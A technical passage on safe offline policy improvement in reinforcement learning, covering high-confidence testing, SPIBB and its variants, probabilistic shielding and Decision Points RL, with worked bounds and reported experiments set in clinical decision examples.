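In the earlier example with 21 actions, the naive learner nearly always proposes a rare action whose only recorded reward was 1. The behaviour policy takes that action once in 1,020 decisions, so held-out rows with that action get a weight of 1,020 and all others get 0. On 1,020 held-out rows, the proposal would pass a t-test only if the action earned a reward at least four times, which has a probability of about 0.03%. The clinic therefore keeps the behaviour policy and averages a reward of 0.643 per decision instead of 0.3.

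Now suppose the candidate is to choose action A every time, a real improvement of 0.00686 per decision. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2025), in *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization*, estimate such a gain directly, as the average of Y(W − 1), where Y is the reward and W the weight. Here W is 1.02 for A and 0 for everything else. Each decision for A that paid contributes 0.02, each rare action that paid contributes −1, and the rest contribute nothing. The range is 1.02, so with δ = 0.05 the average Hoeffding bound rises above zero when

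n > 1.02² × ln(20) / (2 × 0.00686²) ≈ 33,000.

At that size the candidate has roughly an even chance of passing.

Most of those 33,000 decisions are needed only because the bound is crude. After adding 1 to every value so that none is negative, the capped inequality would need about 3,000. It needs fewer because nearly all the values are close together, which makes its bound tighter. A t-test would need only about 350, but with so few rows for the rare actions, its error rate can be well above 5%.

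Suppose the rare actions really paid 80% of the time, so always choosing A would be a mistake. There is a 21% chance that 100 held-out decisions include no rare action that paid. Every contribution is then 0 or 0.02, so the observed standard deviation is tiny and the t-test accepts the wrong policy by a wide margin.

### Why the test favours small changes

*Diverse Exploration for Fast and Safe Policy Improvement* (Cohen, Yu and Wright, 2018) points out that candidates resembling the behaviour policy have the best chance of passing, because their importance-weighted estimates vary least. Suppose one of the 20 rare actions always produced a reward. Choosing it every time would gain about fifty times as much as always choosing A, but a Hoeffding test would need some 12 million held-out decisions to accept that policy. Cohen and colleagues suggest deploying several different policies that have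 passed, so that later candidates are not all judged on data from a single policy, but this again requires new trials.

Better estimators help without new data. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) combines importance weighting with a model's predictions, so the weights have less error to correct when the model is accurate. Its Mountain Car experiment deployed the candidate with the highest lower bound on its value, or kept the behaviour policy if no bound exceeded that policy's value. Using the doubly robust estimator improved on the behaviour policy by much more than using plain importance weighting, under which policies very different from the behaviour policy could not pass the test. Thomas and Brunskill extended the method in *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* and often reduced the mean squared error by orders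 of magnitude. A more accurate estimate still needs a valid bound, and the one in the Mountain Car experiment, an estimate minus a multiple of its standard error, is approximate.

Bastani and colleagues instead account for the test when choosing the candidate, trading off its predicted gain against its expected z-score (the gain divided by its standard error). When there is only one decision per person, going half as far towards a new policy halves both the gain and the standard error, so a smaller step alone doesn't make the test easier to pass. The candidate is more likely to pass if it makes larger changes for people whose predicted benefit is large relative to the noise and stays near the behaviour policy for everyone else.

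They tried this on data from a trial of 22 text messages encouraging flu vaccination. The trial had randomly assigned about 680,000 pharmacy patients to one of the messages or to a control group. A model trained on 474,667 of them predicted that sending each person the message that looked best for them would raise the vaccination rate by 20%. On the 203,429 held-out patients, the estimated gain was 3.5% and not statistically significant. Only about 9,000 of those patients (about 4.5%) had received the treatment the policy would have chosen.

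A policy from the new method had a similar estimated gain and passed at the 95% level. Another, with half the gain, passed at the 99% level; it chose at random among an average of nine treatments per patient. But Bastani and colleagues pick out both policies by their results on the held-out patients. If they chose them after seeing those results, the true confidence levels are somewhat lower.

### Testing many candidates

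An error rate of 5% applies to a single test. If a clinic tests two policies on the same held-out data and deploys whichever passes, the error rate can reach 10%. With 20 bad candidates and independent tests, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. This is the optimiser's curse again, in the held-out data that were meant to prevent it. High Confidence Policy Improvement tests only one candidate for this reason.

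Repeated rounds of testing have the same problem. The original paper limited the chance of any error over k rounds to 2δ. Thomas (2017), in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*, corrected this limit to kδ, so for ten rounds at 5% it is 50% instead of 10%. The original paper's experiments also reused old test data in later rounds, which strictly speaking voids the guarantee after the first change of policy.

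*Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* (Hu, Yan and colleagues, 2024) applies repeated testing to a planner for automated cars. The planner adopts a new policy only if the new policy's bootstrap bound exceeds the current policy's estimated performance. The paper describes the result as monotonic improvement, which is too strong because the bootstrap is approximate and each update adds a risk of error.

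A clinic can test more candidates if it accepts wider margins. Dividing δ by the number of candidates keeps the overall error rate at or below δ. For 20 candidates and δ = 0.05, this replaces ln(20) in the Hoeffding bound with ln(400), which is twice as large. The clinic therefore needs twice as much held-out data to keep the same margin.

*Policy Learning with Confidence* (Chernozhukov, Lee and colleagues, 2025) computes lower bounds that hold for every policy on a list at once and picks the policy with the highest bound, without a separate test. Because the bounds all hold together, the chosen policy's bound needs no further correction. The margin between an estimate and its bound is 1.64 standard errors for one policy and about 2.8 for 20 policies with independent errors. For the 3.5 billion policies in the earlier hospital example, it would be at most about 6.7. These figures assume that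 errors are close to normal, which is hard to believe for policies whose estimates rest on a handful of rows.

### What a failed test costs

When data are limited, usually no new policy will pass a strict test, so the hospital carries on as before. Supporters of testing can argue that this does little harm, because the hospital loses only an improvement that it had no reliable way to recognise. That is a good argument if current practice is decent, but if it is poor, the hospital keeps losing whatever a better policy would have gained, and this loss does not count as an error under the test's guarantee.

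Failing the test is also only weak evidence against the candidate. With 1,000 held-out decisions, the Hoeffding test would reject the policy of always choosing A every time, even though it is the best policy. The result also applies to the policy as a whole, so a candidate with nine good changes and one very bad one can fail without any indication of which change caused the failure.

### Whether an improvement is easier to find than the best policy

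A hospital could ask for less than the best policy in the hope of needing less data. Bastani, Bastani and Chen (2026), in *A Hierarchy of Policy Learning Problems*, study this in a model with k types of patient, two treatments, and n recorded outcomes for every combination of type and treatment. An algorithm may abstain, but its probability of being wrong must be at most δ. They ask how large n must be for its probability of abstaining to be at most δ too.

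For the best policy, suppose the choice of treatment makes a difference of at least τ for every type. Let σ² be the largest variance, over types, of the difference between one outcome under each treatment. Then

n = 8σ² ln(2k/δ) / τ² is enough, and n must be at least σ² ln(1/(6δ)) / (2τ²).

With 20 types, σ² = 0.5, τ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, these limits are about 2,700 and 30 outcomes per combination, so the theory gives only a wide range.

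The limits for finding an improving policy are the same, but they apply under a much weaker condition: one type does better by at least τ on the first treatment, and another does better by at least τ on the second. The remaining types can have effects of any size, including effects arbitrarily close to zero. No finite n is then enough to be sure of the best policy, but a wrong choice for patients with almost no treatment effect does almost no harm.

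"Improving" here means doing better than giving everyone the same treatment, which is a different baseline from a clinician's varied practice. The model's datasets also have the same number of rows for every combination, so they can be small but can't have low coverage.

Proving that a policy is an improvement takes less data than proving that it is the best, and uneven data can make the difference much larger, as in the example with 21 actions. To prove that always choosing A is an improvement, the clinic only has to show that A has a higher average reward than the other 20 actions taken together. If it compares the two groups of held-out rows directly, an exact Hoeffding bound needs about a dozen rows for the rare actions combined, or some 640 decisions in all. To prove that A is the best action, the clinic has to compare it with each of the others separately. That takes about 25 rows for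 each rare action, or 25,000 decisions, about forty times as many.

If a hospital's candidate policies keep failing the test, it might only want to know whether any improving policy exists, for instance to decide whether to run a randomised trial. Answering that can take even less data, because an algorithm can pool weak evidence across many types without identifying which patients benefit. Bastani and colleagues construct a case in which one outcome per combination is enough to show that an improving policy exists, while the data needed to find one grow with the number of types. Their proof covers only algorithms that assign a treatment first to the types with the strongest evidence for it. The growth is also very slow, and even a million types would multiply the minimum amount of data by less than 2.4.

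## Copying the behaviour policy wherever the data are thin

A test of a whole policy can reject nine good changes because of one bad one. Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping, or SPIBB, instead decides separately for each state-action pair whether to depart from the behaviour policy. (Bootstrapping here means falling back on the behaviour policy, and has nothing to do with value targets or resampling.)

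The case for this is that data are rarely thin everywhere. A hospital may have thousands of rows for each of two common treatments and three for an unusual one. It can still learn from its records about the common treatments, despite having little evidence about the unusual one. Laroche and colleagues, who introduced SPIBB, compare it to a learner that knows what it knows and asks the behaviour policy for help with the rest.

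### The algorithm

The user supplies the behaviour policy β and a count threshold N. SPIBB then works as follows.

1. Mark every state-action pair with a count below N as rare.
2. Estimate the MDP from the observed frequencies, as Basic RL does.
3. Starting from β, compute the Q value of every pair in the estimated MDP under the current policy.
4. In each state, give every rare action exactly the probability that β gives it. Add up β's probabilities for the remaining actions, and give the whole sum to whichever of them has the highest Q value.
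5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the policy stops changing.

Laroche and colleagues prove that the resulting policy has the highest value in the estimated MDP among all policies that copy β on the rare pairs. Computing it takes about as long as running Basic RL.

SPIBB can change the policy in a state only if at least two actions there are well sampled. If clinicians gave fluids 10,000 times in some state and every other treatment fewer than N times each, the policy for that state stays the same. A large dataset may therefore produce no changes if each state has only one well-sampled action.

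### One state with four actions

Laroche and colleagues illustrate step 4 with a single state. The last column shows a relaxed variant, which treats β's probability for a rare action as an upper limit instead of copying it.

| Action | Estimated Q | Data | β | SPIBB | Relaxed variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Rare | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | Ample | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | Ample | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
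| 4 | 4 | Rare | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Basic RL would always choose action 4. SPIBB keeps actions 1 and 4 at their old probabilities and moves action 2's probability of 0.4 to action 3, so the average estimate rises from 2.6 to 3.0.

That gain of 0.4 is the probability moved (0.4) times the difference between two well-supported estimates (3 − 2). The estimates for the rare actions cancel out. Suppose the 4 for action 4 came from three lucky rows and its true value is 0. Basic RL's policy is then worth 0, β is worth 1.8 and SPIBB's policy is worth 2.2, still 0.4 more than β.

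The relaxed variant also takes the 0.1 probability from action 1, which raises the average estimate to 3.2. But this extra gain depends on an estimate from very few rows. If action 1 is really worth 10, dropping it lowers the true average by 0.7, and the relaxed policy ends up 0.3 below β. For this reason, only the version that copies β exactly has a safety guarantee. Laroche and colleagues call the exact version Π_b-SPIBB and the relaxed one Π_≤b-SPIBB, and they report most of their best results for the relaxed one.

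In the earlier example with 21 actions, any threshold between 2 and 1,000 leaves A as the only well-sampled action, so SPIBB returns the behaviour policy and its reward of 0.643. The relaxed variant can do slightly better by moving probability to A from the rare actions with a recorded reward of 0, which are 14 of the twenty on average. Its expected reward is about 0.648, which achieves 70% of the possible improvement.

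### Experiments in a small grid

Laroche and colleagues ran their first test on a 5 × 5 grid, where a program has to get from one corner to the opposite one. A move goes in the intended direction 75% of the time, sideways 20% and backwards 5%. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, and γ is 0.95. The behaviour policy scores 0.4 and the best possible policy 0.6. They ran every method 100,000 times at each dataset size, from 10 to 10,000 trajectories.

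Basic RL improved on the behaviour policy on average, but it remained well below the optimum and did not improve steadily as the datasets grew. The worst 1% of its runs were sometimes terrible even with very large datasets, because some state-action pairs still appeared only once or twice.

The relaxed variant outperformed the behaviour policy even in its worst 1% of runs. Exact copying did nearly as well, and was slightly worse than the behaviour policy only with a low threshold and ten trajectories. A method that subtracts a penalty for rarely taken actions matched them on average, but had some catastrophic runs on small datasets. Testing whole policies with a t-test was close to safe but improved less on the behaviour policy. It worked best with an error rate of 0.9, which means the bounds held with only 10% confidence.

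The relaxed variant probably succeeded partly because the behaviour policy was competent. A decent policy tends to avoid bad actions, so an action's rarity is some evidence against it. When Laroche and colleagues collected the data with a uniformly random policy, exact copying did slightly better than the relaxed variant. Basic RL also became safe with 100 or more trajectories, and both versions of SPIBB were slightly unsafe with 20 or fewer trajectories and a threshold of 10 or less.

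### Weak and strong behaviour policies

A second set of experiments used randomly generated problems with 50 states and four actions, and varied the quality of the behaviour policy on a scale where 0 is a uniformly random policy and 1 is an optimal one.

When the behaviour policy had a quality of 0.1, SPIBB was too cautious, because it copied poor decisions wherever it lacked data. Basic RL and the penalty method did best both on average and in their worst runs, since almost any change to a policy that bad is an improvement. SPIBB caught up only on the larger datasets.

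At 0.9 the ranking changed, and the relaxed variant had the best average, though Basic RL was not far behind. In the worst 1% of runs, only the two versions of SPIBB were safe, and even they could lose a little. Laroche and colleagues still consider a loss of half the distance between the behaviour policy and the optimum good performance. Here, that loss is only 5% of the distance between random behaviour and the optimum.

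These results suggest asking how good current practice is before choosing a method. SPIBB assumes that copying the behaviour policy is acceptable when there is little evidence. This is reasonable when the policy reflects the decisions of trained clinicians, but much less so when it is a rule that somebody set up in a hurry and never revisited.

### A neural network version

Counting rows only works when states repeat exactly. For continuous states, Laroche and colleagues use a pseudo-count, which sums the similarity between the current state and each recorded state with the same action. Similarity is 1 for identical states, falls as the distance grows, and is 0 beyond a distance of 1. They combine this with DQN by changing the target so that it weights the values of rare actions in the next state by β's probabilities and takes the maximum only over the well-sampled actions. An overestimate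 for an action that β almost never takes then contributes only in proportion to β's small probability of taking it.

The test used a simulated helicopter with nine combinations of thrust. The helicopter received up to 10 for leaving the area near a target corner and −1 for going too fast. Each dataset size had 300 runs. On 10,000 rows, ordinary DQN averaged about −0.5, and its worst 10% of runs averaged −1, the lowest possible score. The SPIBB version beat the behaviour policy on average at every threshold from 1 upwards. Its worst 10% of runs also beat the behaviour policy at thresholds from about 8 upwards.

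The 300 runs comprise 15 training runs on each of 20 datasets, so the worst 10% could come from just two or three unlucky datasets. Repeated training on one dataset still shows how much the results depend on the random seed. In a preliminary experiment with a single dataset, DQN learned very different policies from different seeds, whereas SPIBB's results were stable once the threshold reached 4.

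SPIBB's guarantee does not cover the neural network version. *Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) proves related results for learned representations, but its learner keeps collecting new data.

### What the guarantee supports

The value of a well-sampled action depends on later states where the data may be thin, so the proof for exact copying has to deal with sequences. Laroche and colleagues treat several decisions as one long step, which begins with a well-sampled action and continues through any copied rare actions until the policy next picks a well-sampled one. The argument requires β itself to have collected the dataset, because the learner can then estimate from the data what tends to follow when β handles those decisions, without a separate estimate for each rare action.

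They start from an earlier result about Basic RL. Write |S| for the number of states and |A| for the number of actions. If every pair has a count of at least

N = 8 V_max² / (ζ² (1 − γ)²) × ln( 2|S||A| 2^|S| / δ ),

then with probability at least 1 − δ, Basic RL's policy is at most ζ worse than the behaviour policy.

The grid has 25 states, four actions, γ = 0.95 and values up to 1. For a margin of ζ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the fraction is 8/(0.01 × 0.0025) = 320,000 and the logarithm is about 25.6. The formula requires about 8.2 million visits to each of the 100 state-action pairs, or at least 820 million rows. The largest datasets in the experiment had 10,000 trajectories, probably around 200,000 rows.

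SPIBB removes the condition that every pair must reach N, since it copies β on those that don't. Its own guarantee has the margin

ζ = 4 V_max/(1 − γ) × √( (2/N) × ln( 2|S||A| 2^|S| / δ ) ) − G,

where G is the learned policy's gain over β in the estimated MDP. Leaving G aside, a margin of 0.1 now requires a threshold of about 32.8 million, four times as high as before.

The experiments mostly used thresholds between 5 and 20. The first term of the formula is about 256 at N = 5 and about 128 at N = 20, and G makes little difference because it cannot exceed 1. The behaviour policy scores 0.4 and no policy can score below 0, so the largest possible loss is 0.4. At these thresholds, the theorem is therefore consistent with every policy, including one that never reaches the goal. Laroche and colleagues remark that the theory predicts the small losses in their random problems, but it would have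 been equally consistent with total failure at those thresholds.

Much of the excess comes from the long horizon. The proof allows for every estimate to be wrong in the most harmful direction at every step, which puts (1 − γ)² in the denominator and multiplies the requirement by 400. The 2^|S| factor allows for errors in any combination of next states and accounts for about two-thirds of the logarithm. For a single decision among 21 actions with rewards of 0 or 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives the same margin and confidence with about 1,350 rows per action.

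Thresholds in the millions are far higher than most problems need, but a threshold of 10 isn't necessarily safe. In the 21-action example with ten rows for each rare action, SPIBB with a threshold of N = 11 copies the behaviour policy and gets a reward of 0.643. With N = 10, SPIBB treats every action as well sampled and becomes Basic RL, and the average reward falls to about 0.58.

The theorem proves that a high enough threshold makes the loss small, whatever the coverage elsewhere. The evidence for practical thresholds comes from simulations, and later papers have used values from 1 to 1,000. A hospital has no comparable way to find out which value suits it.

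### Limiting changes by degrees

With a threshold of 10, SPIBB freezes an action with nine rows and lets the policy choose one with ten rows every time. Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, replace this cut-off with a budget. In each state s, the new policy π must satisfy

Σ e(s, a) × |π(a | s) − β(a | s)| ≤ ε,

where the sum runs over the actions and e(s, a) is an error margin proportional to 1/√n(s, a). Changing the probability of an action with 4 rows uses up ten times as much of the budget as the same change to an action with 400.

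Suppose actions 1 and 4 in the table above have 4 rows each, and actions 2 and 3 have 400 each. With the error margin for a 25-state problem and a budget of ε = 1, the best permitted policy drops actions 1 and 2, chooses action 3 about 70% of the time, and raises the probability of action 4 from 20% to about 30%. Neither version of SPIBB could raise the probability of action 4. The increase helps if the estimate for action 4 is roughly right, and does limited harm if it isn't.

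Finding the best permitted policy requires solving a linear program in every state. A faster approximation, Approx-Soft-SPIBB, repeatedly moves probability from the action with the lowest estimate to the one with the largest gain per unit of error. Approx-Soft-SPIBB took about twice as long as Basic RL.

In random problems with a behaviour policy of quality 0.9, the approximation beat SPIBB on average and in the worst 1% of runs. The worst 0.1% of its runs fell below the behaviour policy only when that policy's quality was 0.9 and there were fewer than 20 trajectories. The approximation also beat SPIBB in the helicopter task, where its results depended less on the exact setting than SPIBB's did.

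The theoretical guarantee is weaker than the experimental results. Nadjahi and colleagues prove one bound for policies that improve on β in every state of the estimated MDP. The algorithm is guaranteed to produce such a policy only if it stops after one round of improvement. The bound on the loss is then ε V_max/(1 − γ), which is 40 for γ = 0.95, values up to 1 and the budget of ε = 2 from the random problems.

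Their bound for the full algorithm also assumes that, after any state-action pair, the average error margin of the next pair under β is less than 1/γ times that of the current pair, or about 1.05 times when γ = 0.95. Ordinary branching can violate this assumption. Suppose one pair has 400 rows, which lead equally often to four states that no other pair leads to, and β chooses evenly among four actions in each state. Each next pair then has about 25 rows and an error margin four times as large.

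Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations*, showed that the claim that Soft-SPIBB is provably safe does not hold. Their corrected versions, called Adv-Soft-SPIBB, are provably safe but need huge amounts of data before the bounds become useful. Another of their variants, a heuristic, performed best of the whole family on their two benchmarks.

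### When the behaviour policy has to be estimated

When β is unknown, Simão and colleagues run SPIBB with an estimate of it from the same dataset. Their guarantee adds a term to the permitted loss:

2 R_max/(1 − γ) × √( (3|S||A| + 4 ln(1/δ′)) / (2m) ),

where m is the number of trajectories, and the overall error rate rises by 2δ′. In the 5 × 5 grid with δ′ = 0.05, the extra term is about 5 for 10,000 trajectories. It takes some 25 million to bring it down to 0.1.

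No choice of threshold can reduce this term. Simão and colleagues explain that the term is necessary because without it one could take an empty dataset, pretend that an optimal policy had produced it, and expect an improvement.

Estimating the behaviour policy β did little harm in small random problems, where SPIBB's average was slightly higher with the estimate than with the true β. The helicopter task was harder. For it, Simão and colleagues generated 1,000 datasets of each size and estimated β either from pseudo-counts or with a neural network trained to imitate the recorded actions. The true behaviour policy averages 2.27.

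| Method | How it gets β | Runs above β's average, 3,000 rows | Mean score | Runs above β's average, 10,000 rows | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIBB | Known | 92.8% | 2.85 | 99.2% | 3.34 |
| SPIBB | Neural network | 58.2% | 2.29 | 97.3% | 2.97 |
| SPIBB | Pseudo-counts | 51.4% | 2.23 | 93.0% | 2.75 |
| Soft-SPIBB | Known | 99.0% | 2.99 | 100% | 3.54 |
| Soft-SPIBB | Neural network | 76.0% | 2.48 | 99.6% | 3.30 |
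| Soft-SPIBB | Pseudo-counts | 78.5% | 2.66 | 98.0% | 3.45 |
| DQN | Not used | 0.1% | −0.77 | 7.6% | 0.25 |

Estimating β reduces SPIBB's advantage fairly little with 10,000 rows, but removes most of it with 3,000. Because the scores contain measurement noise, the true behaviour policy scores above its own average in about half of all evaluations. SPIBB's 51.4% is therefore no better than keeping the behaviour policy. Its bad runs are also much worse, with a score of 1.21 at the bottom 1%, against 2.18 for the behaviour policy.

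The weakness comes mostly from imitating β imperfectly. On 3,000 rows, the neural network's copy of β averages only 1.47 and the pseudo-count copy 1.22. SPIBB recovers nearly all of the difference, but its improvements go towards repairing the copy. A hospital could avoid that loss by leaving poorly recorded decisions to the clinicians, who can carry on as before without anyone estimating their policy.

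### Getting more from the same rows

Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues (2023), in *More for Less*, gave tighter bounds for SPIBB, which Engelen, Pérez and Suilen (2025), in *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure*, restate and build on. A decision with many possible next states can be rewritten as a chain of two-way branches, and the bound then no longer needs the factor 2^|S|. The sufficient threshold becomes

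N = 32 V_max² / (ζ² (1 − γ)²) × ln( 8|S|²|A|² / δ ).

(Engelen and colleagues print ζ where the formula should have ζ².) For the 25-state grid, this bound lowers the requirement from 32.8 million visits to about 18.3 million. The reduction is greater in larger problems. With 1,000 states and four actions, the requirement falls from about 900 million visits to 28 million. A sharper version of the bound, using exact quantiles of a beta distribution, lowers the grid's requirement to about 13.3 million. At a threshold of 20, the permitted loss is still about 63.

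Engelen and colleagues use knowledge about the environment to learn more from the same data. In the grid, the chance of slipping is the same in many squares, so a row from one square is also evidence about the others. Their method pools the rows for all pairs known to share the same probabilities and compares the pooled count with the threshold. The user must know which probabilities are equal, but doesn't need to know their values.

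They also remove some actions before looking at any data. The rewards and the possible transitions determine the best and worst results that could follow each action. An optimal policy will never choose an action whose best possible result is worse than another action's worst. A more precise version of this check was impractical because one solver took six hours to show that a single state-action pair could not be removed, and another stopped without an answer after twelve.

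Across five simulated environments with 1,024 runs each, removing actions or pooling reduced the data needed by a factor of roughly 100 in several cases. Pooling has no effect where no probabilities are shared, as in the Pac-Man environment, and removing actions helped in only two of the five environments.

Pooling also made some of the worst runs worse than under ordinary SPIBB, because a wrong estimate affects every pair that shares it. Raising the threshold from 200 to 1,000 suppressed the effect in a rock-paper-scissors game. Engelen and colleagues add that all the losses stayed within the permitted margin, but this is weak reassurance because the margins were so large. The margin was about 2,895 in their taxi environment, and in rock-paper-scissors it was 41 at the lower threshold and 19 at the higher one. Even in the 25-state grid, the permitted loss at a threshold of 200 is more than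 twenty times the highest possible return.

Pooling would not make the guarantee apply in the original experiment either. Even if all of the roughly 200,000 rows in the largest grid dataset counted towards a single pair, that pair would still be far short of 13.3 million.

### Shielding the policy that SPIBB copies

Where the data are thin, SPIBB copies the behaviour policy's mistakes too, so copying dangerous behaviour counts as safe. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) adds a shield that blocks certain actions before SPIBB begins. The user has to list the states to avoid and those to reach, and to know which transitions are possible.

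The method puts an interval around each estimated transition probability, wide enough to give 90% confidence that all the intervals contain the true values. For each action, it then computes the probability of reaching a target state without entering an unsafe one, assuming the worst probabilities within the intervals and the safest choices afterwards. It blocks the action if the probability of failure exceeds a limit, which is 20% in three of the benchmarks and 1% in the fourth. It splits the behaviour policy's probability for blocked actions equally among the permitted ones. SPIBB then tries to improve on this shielded policy instead of the original one.

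Galesloot and colleagues ran four benchmarks 1,000 times each, with thresholds of 3 or 7. Shielding generally improved both the average and the worst 1% of runs, but the improvement faded as the datasets grew. The largest effect was in a Pac-Man maze with about 118,000 states, where the worst 1% of shielded runs scored higher than the average unshielded run at every dataset size.

On the smallest datasets, however, the data have almost no effect on the shield. In the random problems, a state-action pair with three rows gets a margin of about ±1.27 around each probability, so the interval covers everything from 0 to 1. The worst case is then the most dangerous outcome that can follow the action. The shield's advantage here comes from information about which transitions are possible, which ordinary SPIBB doesn't use. If every action in a state exceeds the limit, the method permits the least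 risky ones, and the shield's guarantee no longer applies there.

A shield can also block an action that has a small risk and a large benefit. In Frozen Lake, where a program has to cross a slippery grid without falling into holes, the shielded policies learned from small datasets avoided the holes but never reached the goal.

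## Changing a few well-observed decisions and deferring on the rest

SPIBB returns a complete policy, so it needs the clinicians' probabilities even in states where it changes nothing. A program that only gives advice doesn't need those probabilities. It can recommend an action in the few states where the records support a change and defer everywhere else, leaving the decision to the clinicians.

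Sharma, Benac and colleagues (2024), in *Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement*, argue that changing only a few decisions also makes a learned policy easier to use. Organisations usually adopt learned policies in steps, and a physician can review a handful of proposed changes much faster than a policy for every possible patient. The approach suits settings where experts make systematic mistakes in common situations. If clinicians often see a certain kind of patient and treat such patients in two different ways, the records contain plenty of evidence about both treatments. An earlier form of the idea appears in Zhang's Harvard bachelor's thesis, *Identifying Decision Points for Safe and Interpretable Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2020).

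### Decision Points RL

The algorithm of Sharma and colleagues, Decision Points RL, starts from two averages. V̂(s) is the average discounted return that followed a visit to state s in the records, and Q̂(s, a) is the average return that followed when the clinician took action a there. An action qualifies if

n(s, a) ≥ N and Q̂(s, a) ≥ V̂(s).

A state with at least one qualifying action is a decision point. In all other states the algorithm defers.

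The algorithm then plans over the decision points alone. If clinicians typically made three decisions of their own between one decision point and the next, it treats that stretch as a single jump and estimates the jump's probability, reward and discount from the recorded trajectories. Those trajectories already include the effects of the clinicians' decisions, so the algorithm doesn't need to model those decisions. Like SPIBB, it alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it, but it chooses only among qualifying actions.

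In the earlier example with 21 actions, SPIBB changed nothing because only A had enough rows. Decision Points RL compares A's average, about 0.65, with the average over all 1,020 rows, about 0.643. It recommends A about 99.9% of the time and otherwise defers, so its expected reward is almost exactly 0.65, the best possible. The comparison is reliable because it pools the twenty rare actions instead of relying on a single row.

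This also means that a recommendation for A replaces all twenty rare actions, whereas SPIBB would have kept them at their old probabilities. If one of them is excellent, the clinic loses the benefit of its staff occasionally using it.

### How much loss the bound permits

The safety proof uses the performance difference lemma. In a deferred state, the new policy's advantage over β is zero because β still makes the decision. At a decision point, the estimated advantage is at least zero, so the true advantage can fall below zero only by the amount of the overestimate. McDiarmid's inequality, a generalisation of Hoeffding's, limits that error for every well-observed pair at once. The limit applies at each decision point separately, so it holds however often the new policy visits each one.

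Let C(N) be the number of state-action pairs with at least N rows. With probability at least 1 − δ,

J(π) − J(β) ≥ − V_max/(1 − γ) × √( ln(C(N)/δ) / N ).

With N = 50, γ = 0.95, C(N) = 100 and δ = 0.05, the logarithm is 7.6 and the square root is 0.39. The permitted loss is 20 × 0.39 × V_max, or about 7.8 times V_max. When rewards are never negative, no policy can lose more than V_max, so the bound is uninformative at this size. (The last line of the paper's proof has 2N in place of N, which would give 5.5, but the steps before it support N.)

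To limit the loss to a tenth of V_max, N would need to be about 304,000. That is still roughly a hundred times lower than the 32.8 million required by SPIBB's original bound in the 25-state grid, which also has 100 pairs. Smaller constants account for a factor of 32, because Decision Points RL compares average returns directly and its proof doesn't involve propagating errors through an estimated MDP. The logarithm accounts for a factor of about 3.4 here, and more in problems with many states.

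Sharma and colleagues emphasise that their bound depends on the number of well-observed pairs rather than the total number. This has a limited effect, because the number is inside a logarithm. If a problem had a million pairs and the bound counted them all, the permitted loss would rise from 7.8 to 11.6 times V_max.

### Changes that may be noise

The threshold ensures that each estimate uses at least N rows, but the rule then compares an action's average with the state's average as if both were exact. In a problem with one decision per patient, the state's average always lies between the averages of its actions, so at least one action equals or exceeds it. If every action has at least N rows, the algorithm therefore never defers in that state, even when all the treatments are equally good.

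Suppose clinicians gave each of two treatments to 50 patients, and the true survival rates are 70% and 72%. The rule recommends the worse treatment about 41% of the time. These errors do little harm on average, because a wrong choice lowers survival by one percentage point compared with the clinicians' even split, and a right choice raises it by the same amount. But they weaken the case for a short list that physicians can review, since physicians would see a clear recommendation without knowing that it was almost as likely to be wrong as right. Reducing the chance of error to 5% would take about 2,800 patients on each treatment.

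The algorithm could require Q̂ to exceed V̂ by a margin that depends on the count. *Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty* (Joshi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2021) describes a similar, older method by Sonabend and colleagues, which runs a hypothesis test in each state to choose between a human expert's policy and the learned one. A test like this would defer more often, and some of the extra deferrals would give up real improvements.

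### Using similar patients

Two patients almost never have identical charts, so for continuous states Decision Points RL finds all recorded states within a distance r of the current one. It counts how often each action was taken in those states and averages the returns that followed each action. The same two conditions then apply, and if several actions qualify, the algorithm recommends the one with the highest average. This version values each action as though clinicians would make every later decision, so it doesn't plan ahead.

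A small radius gives few neighbours and many deferrals. A large one gives more recommendations, but bases them on patients who may respond differently. Let ε_r be the largest difference in true Q value between two states within r of each other, for the same action, and let M be the number of balls of radius r needed to cover the well-observed region. The permitted loss becomes

V_max/(1 − γ) × √( ln(M/δ) / N ) + 3ε_r/(1 − γ).

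(The paper prints 2N in place of N, as before, and does not divide the last term by 1 − γ. But the neighbours' error affects the estimated advantage at every decision, so the performance difference lemma multiplies that error by the effective horizon too.) With γ = 0.95, the last term is 60ε_r. More data cannot reduce this term at a fixed radius, and the hospital does not know ε_r.

### Experiments

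Sharma and colleagues built two small problems in which rival methods fail. The first begins with a choice of three actions. One leads to a "forest" of many states with good outcomes, another to a forest with bad outcomes, and the third, which the behaviour policy usually takes, to a mediocre but safe path. Suppose 200 recorded trajectories enter the good forest and spread over 50 states. Each state then has only about four rows of data, so a method that penalises sparsely recorded states avoids the forest. The average return of all 200 trajectories is still accurate, and Decision Points RL uses that average. PQI, which gives low values to sparsely recorded state-action pairs, had a poor 5% CVaR on this problem even with fairly large datasets.

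The second problem has ten actions, of which eight are rare and disastrous, one is the best, and one is mediocre but common. Conservative Q-learning (CQL), which lowers the estimated values of actions the behaviour policy seldom took, picks the common action if its penalty is strong and risks a disastrous one if the penalty is weak. Neither CQL nor SPIBB consistently learned a safe policy. These problems prove that the failures can happen, but they can't show how common such situations are.

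A third test used a 10 × 10 grid and a "careless expert", who acts optimally except in a few states, where they take the worst action 90% of the time. The 500 random datasets had between 10 and 500 trajectories each. Decision Points RL matched the other methods on average and had a better CVaR. SPIBB's CVaR fell when it had to estimate the behaviour policy, and was then worse than that of Decision Points RL, which doesn't use the behaviour policy.

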